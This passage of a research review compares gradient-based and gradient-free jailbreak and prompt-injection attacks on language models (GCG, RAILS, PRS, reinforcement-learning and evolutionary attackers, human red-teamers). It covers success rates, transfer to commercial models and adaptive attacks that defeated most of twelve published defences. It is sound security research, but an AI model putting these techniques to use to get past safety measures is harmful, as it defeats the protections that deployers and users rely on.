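Nurlanov and colleagues compared RAILS and GCG on Llama-2-7B under more closely matched conditions, giving each a suffix length of 20 tokens and 250,000 evaluations.

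| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45% ± 5 |
| RAILS, search only | 42% ± 4 |
| RAILS, one suffix chosen from the search history | 78% ± 3 |
| Full RAILS | 80% ± 2 |

Without the template, random search and GCG perform about equally well. The large gain comes from how RAILS chooses which suffix to use. It stores every suffix it tries, selects 100 that have a low loss or come from different stages of the search, and checks the model's full replies with a harm classifier. The full version then tries up to 20 of the successful suffixes.

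Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that closing the gap between the loss and real harm matters more than access to gradients. Their results support the claim that closing this gap matters, but not that it matters more than gradients, because the researchers did not give GCG the selection step used in RAILS. GCG also tests hundreds of suffixes at every step and could store them, so it might gain just as much from selection. Their headline comparison on Llama 2, 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG, is less informative than the matched test because it takes the GCG figure from earlier work.

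Random search has a practical advantage when the attacker wants a suffix that works on several models. Gradient attacks usually require the models to share a vocabulary, because the gradient is computed with respect to a particular list of tokens. RAILS, a random search attack, only needs each model's loss on the text. Its transfer attack succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% to Gemini Pro, compared with 53.5% and 12.5% for GCG. The advantage on GPT-4 Turbo is less clear. With the same set of substitute models, RAILS succeeded on only 12.2% of requests, below GCG's 19.5%, though it reached 22.0% with a different set.

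### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. As with image defences, adaptive attacks defeated most of them, with success rates above 90% in most cases, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attack:

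- GCG, which was the only attack that used gradients of the target.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking LLM proposes text, sees how the target responds and learns from its scores. Training updates the attacker's weights but takes no derivatives of the target, so the attack is gradient-free.
- An evolutionary search, in which an LLM rewrites the most promising earlier attempts.
- A competition with more than 500 human participants.

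Nasr and colleagues judge current gradient-based attacks on text to be unreliable, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. They generally recommend the other three kinds of attack. But they tested GCG, a gradient-based attack, against only one defence, RPO, which adds a protective prompt. GCG succeeded there almost as often as reinforcement learning did (96% against 98%), so their judgement rests mainly on earlier experience with gradient-based attacks.

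The evolutionary search also attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, which allows a second, looser comparison. The search made the model carry out an attacker's task in 96% of tests, close to the 100% that the best gradient-based attacks reached in *Claudini*. However, the search had to make an AI agent misuse its tools, while the gradient-based attacks only had to make the model output one word.

The search and the human participants attacked the same 29 scenarios, which combined various defences and models. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. All of these attacks are gradient-free, so access to gradients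 cannot explain their different results.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Gradients appear essential in *Claudini* and unimportant in the matched test by Nurlanov and colleagues, while Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable. RAILS fell far behind GCG in *Claudini* but kept pace with it in the matched test. Both studies ran the two attacks on Llama-2-7B with similar numbers of evaluations, so neither the budget nor the algorithm explains the difference. It probably comes from the target output, which was ten random tokens in *Claudini* and a willing opening phrase in the matched test. Many suffixes can make such a phrase likely because it is ordinary text, while very few lead to ten random tokens.

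A gradient shortlist is most useful when good swaps are rare. If 1% of all swaps lower the loss, a random batch of 512 contains at least one 99.4% of the time, so random search can almost always make progress. If only 0.01% of swaps help, a random batch contains one just 5% of the time. A shortlist with ten times the proportion of useful swaps would raise that chance to 40%. Neither study measured these proportions, but measuring them would directly test the explanation.

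A low loss also does not guarantee a harmful reply. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, Gemma-7B was the model most resistant to PRS, at 46%, because it often produced the target and then refused. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) makes the same criticism of several published attacks and adds that some sampling methods do not optimise for harm at all. Changing the goal of a gradient-based attack can help as much as changing the algorithm. In *Guiding not Forcing* (2025), removing unnecessary constraints from the attack's goal raised its success rate on other models from 18.4% to 50.3%.

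The attacks also search different spaces. GCG can change only the tokens of a short suffix, and most combinations of those tokens are meaningless. A person or an attacking LLM can write a whole message and adapt it to the target's last reply. The equivalent in image attacks would be giving one attacker a much larger perturbation budget. The success of human attackers therefore does not show that gradients are useless within GCG's smaller space.

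The number of queries matters even more for an attacker who can only query the model. GCG's usual 500 steps take 256,000 evaluations, so the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed their search would cover one GCG step and part of a second. When their search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, it needed a median of 37 queries. The number of queries understates the attack's computation, because each query produced a full response and the attack also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite its attempts.

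### Whether the attacks find the same weakness

Attacks of both classes sometimes produce text that resembles what a human attacker might write. *Claudini* reports that many of its gradient-based suffixes against Meta-SecAlign contain fragments that resemble human-written instructions. RAILS begins with random tokens and uses no gradients, yet Nurlanov and colleagues found that its suffixes contain fragments of role-playing and of attempts to override instructions. This suggests that the two classes partly exploit the same weakness, a tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. The evidence is informal, because neither study compares how often these fragments occur in the two classes. The suffixes against OpenAI's safety filter, however, were mostly unreadable.

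Boreiko and colleagues compared GCG and PRS by tracing pairs of neighbouring tokens to the kinds of text in which they usually occur. On Llama-2-7B, successful GCG suffixes contained more pairs typical of Reddit and fewer typical of computer code than the reference collection, while PRS stayed closer to the overall mix. Part of this difference comes from the test design, because the researchers restricted PRS, but not GCG, to the 100,000 most common pairs to satisfy the perplexity limit.

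None of these studies reports which individual requests each attack broke on the same model, so the overlap between the requests broken by gradient-based and gradient-free attacks is unknown. The matched test of RAILS and GCG would be a good place to start measuring it, since the two attacks had equal budgets and similar success rates.
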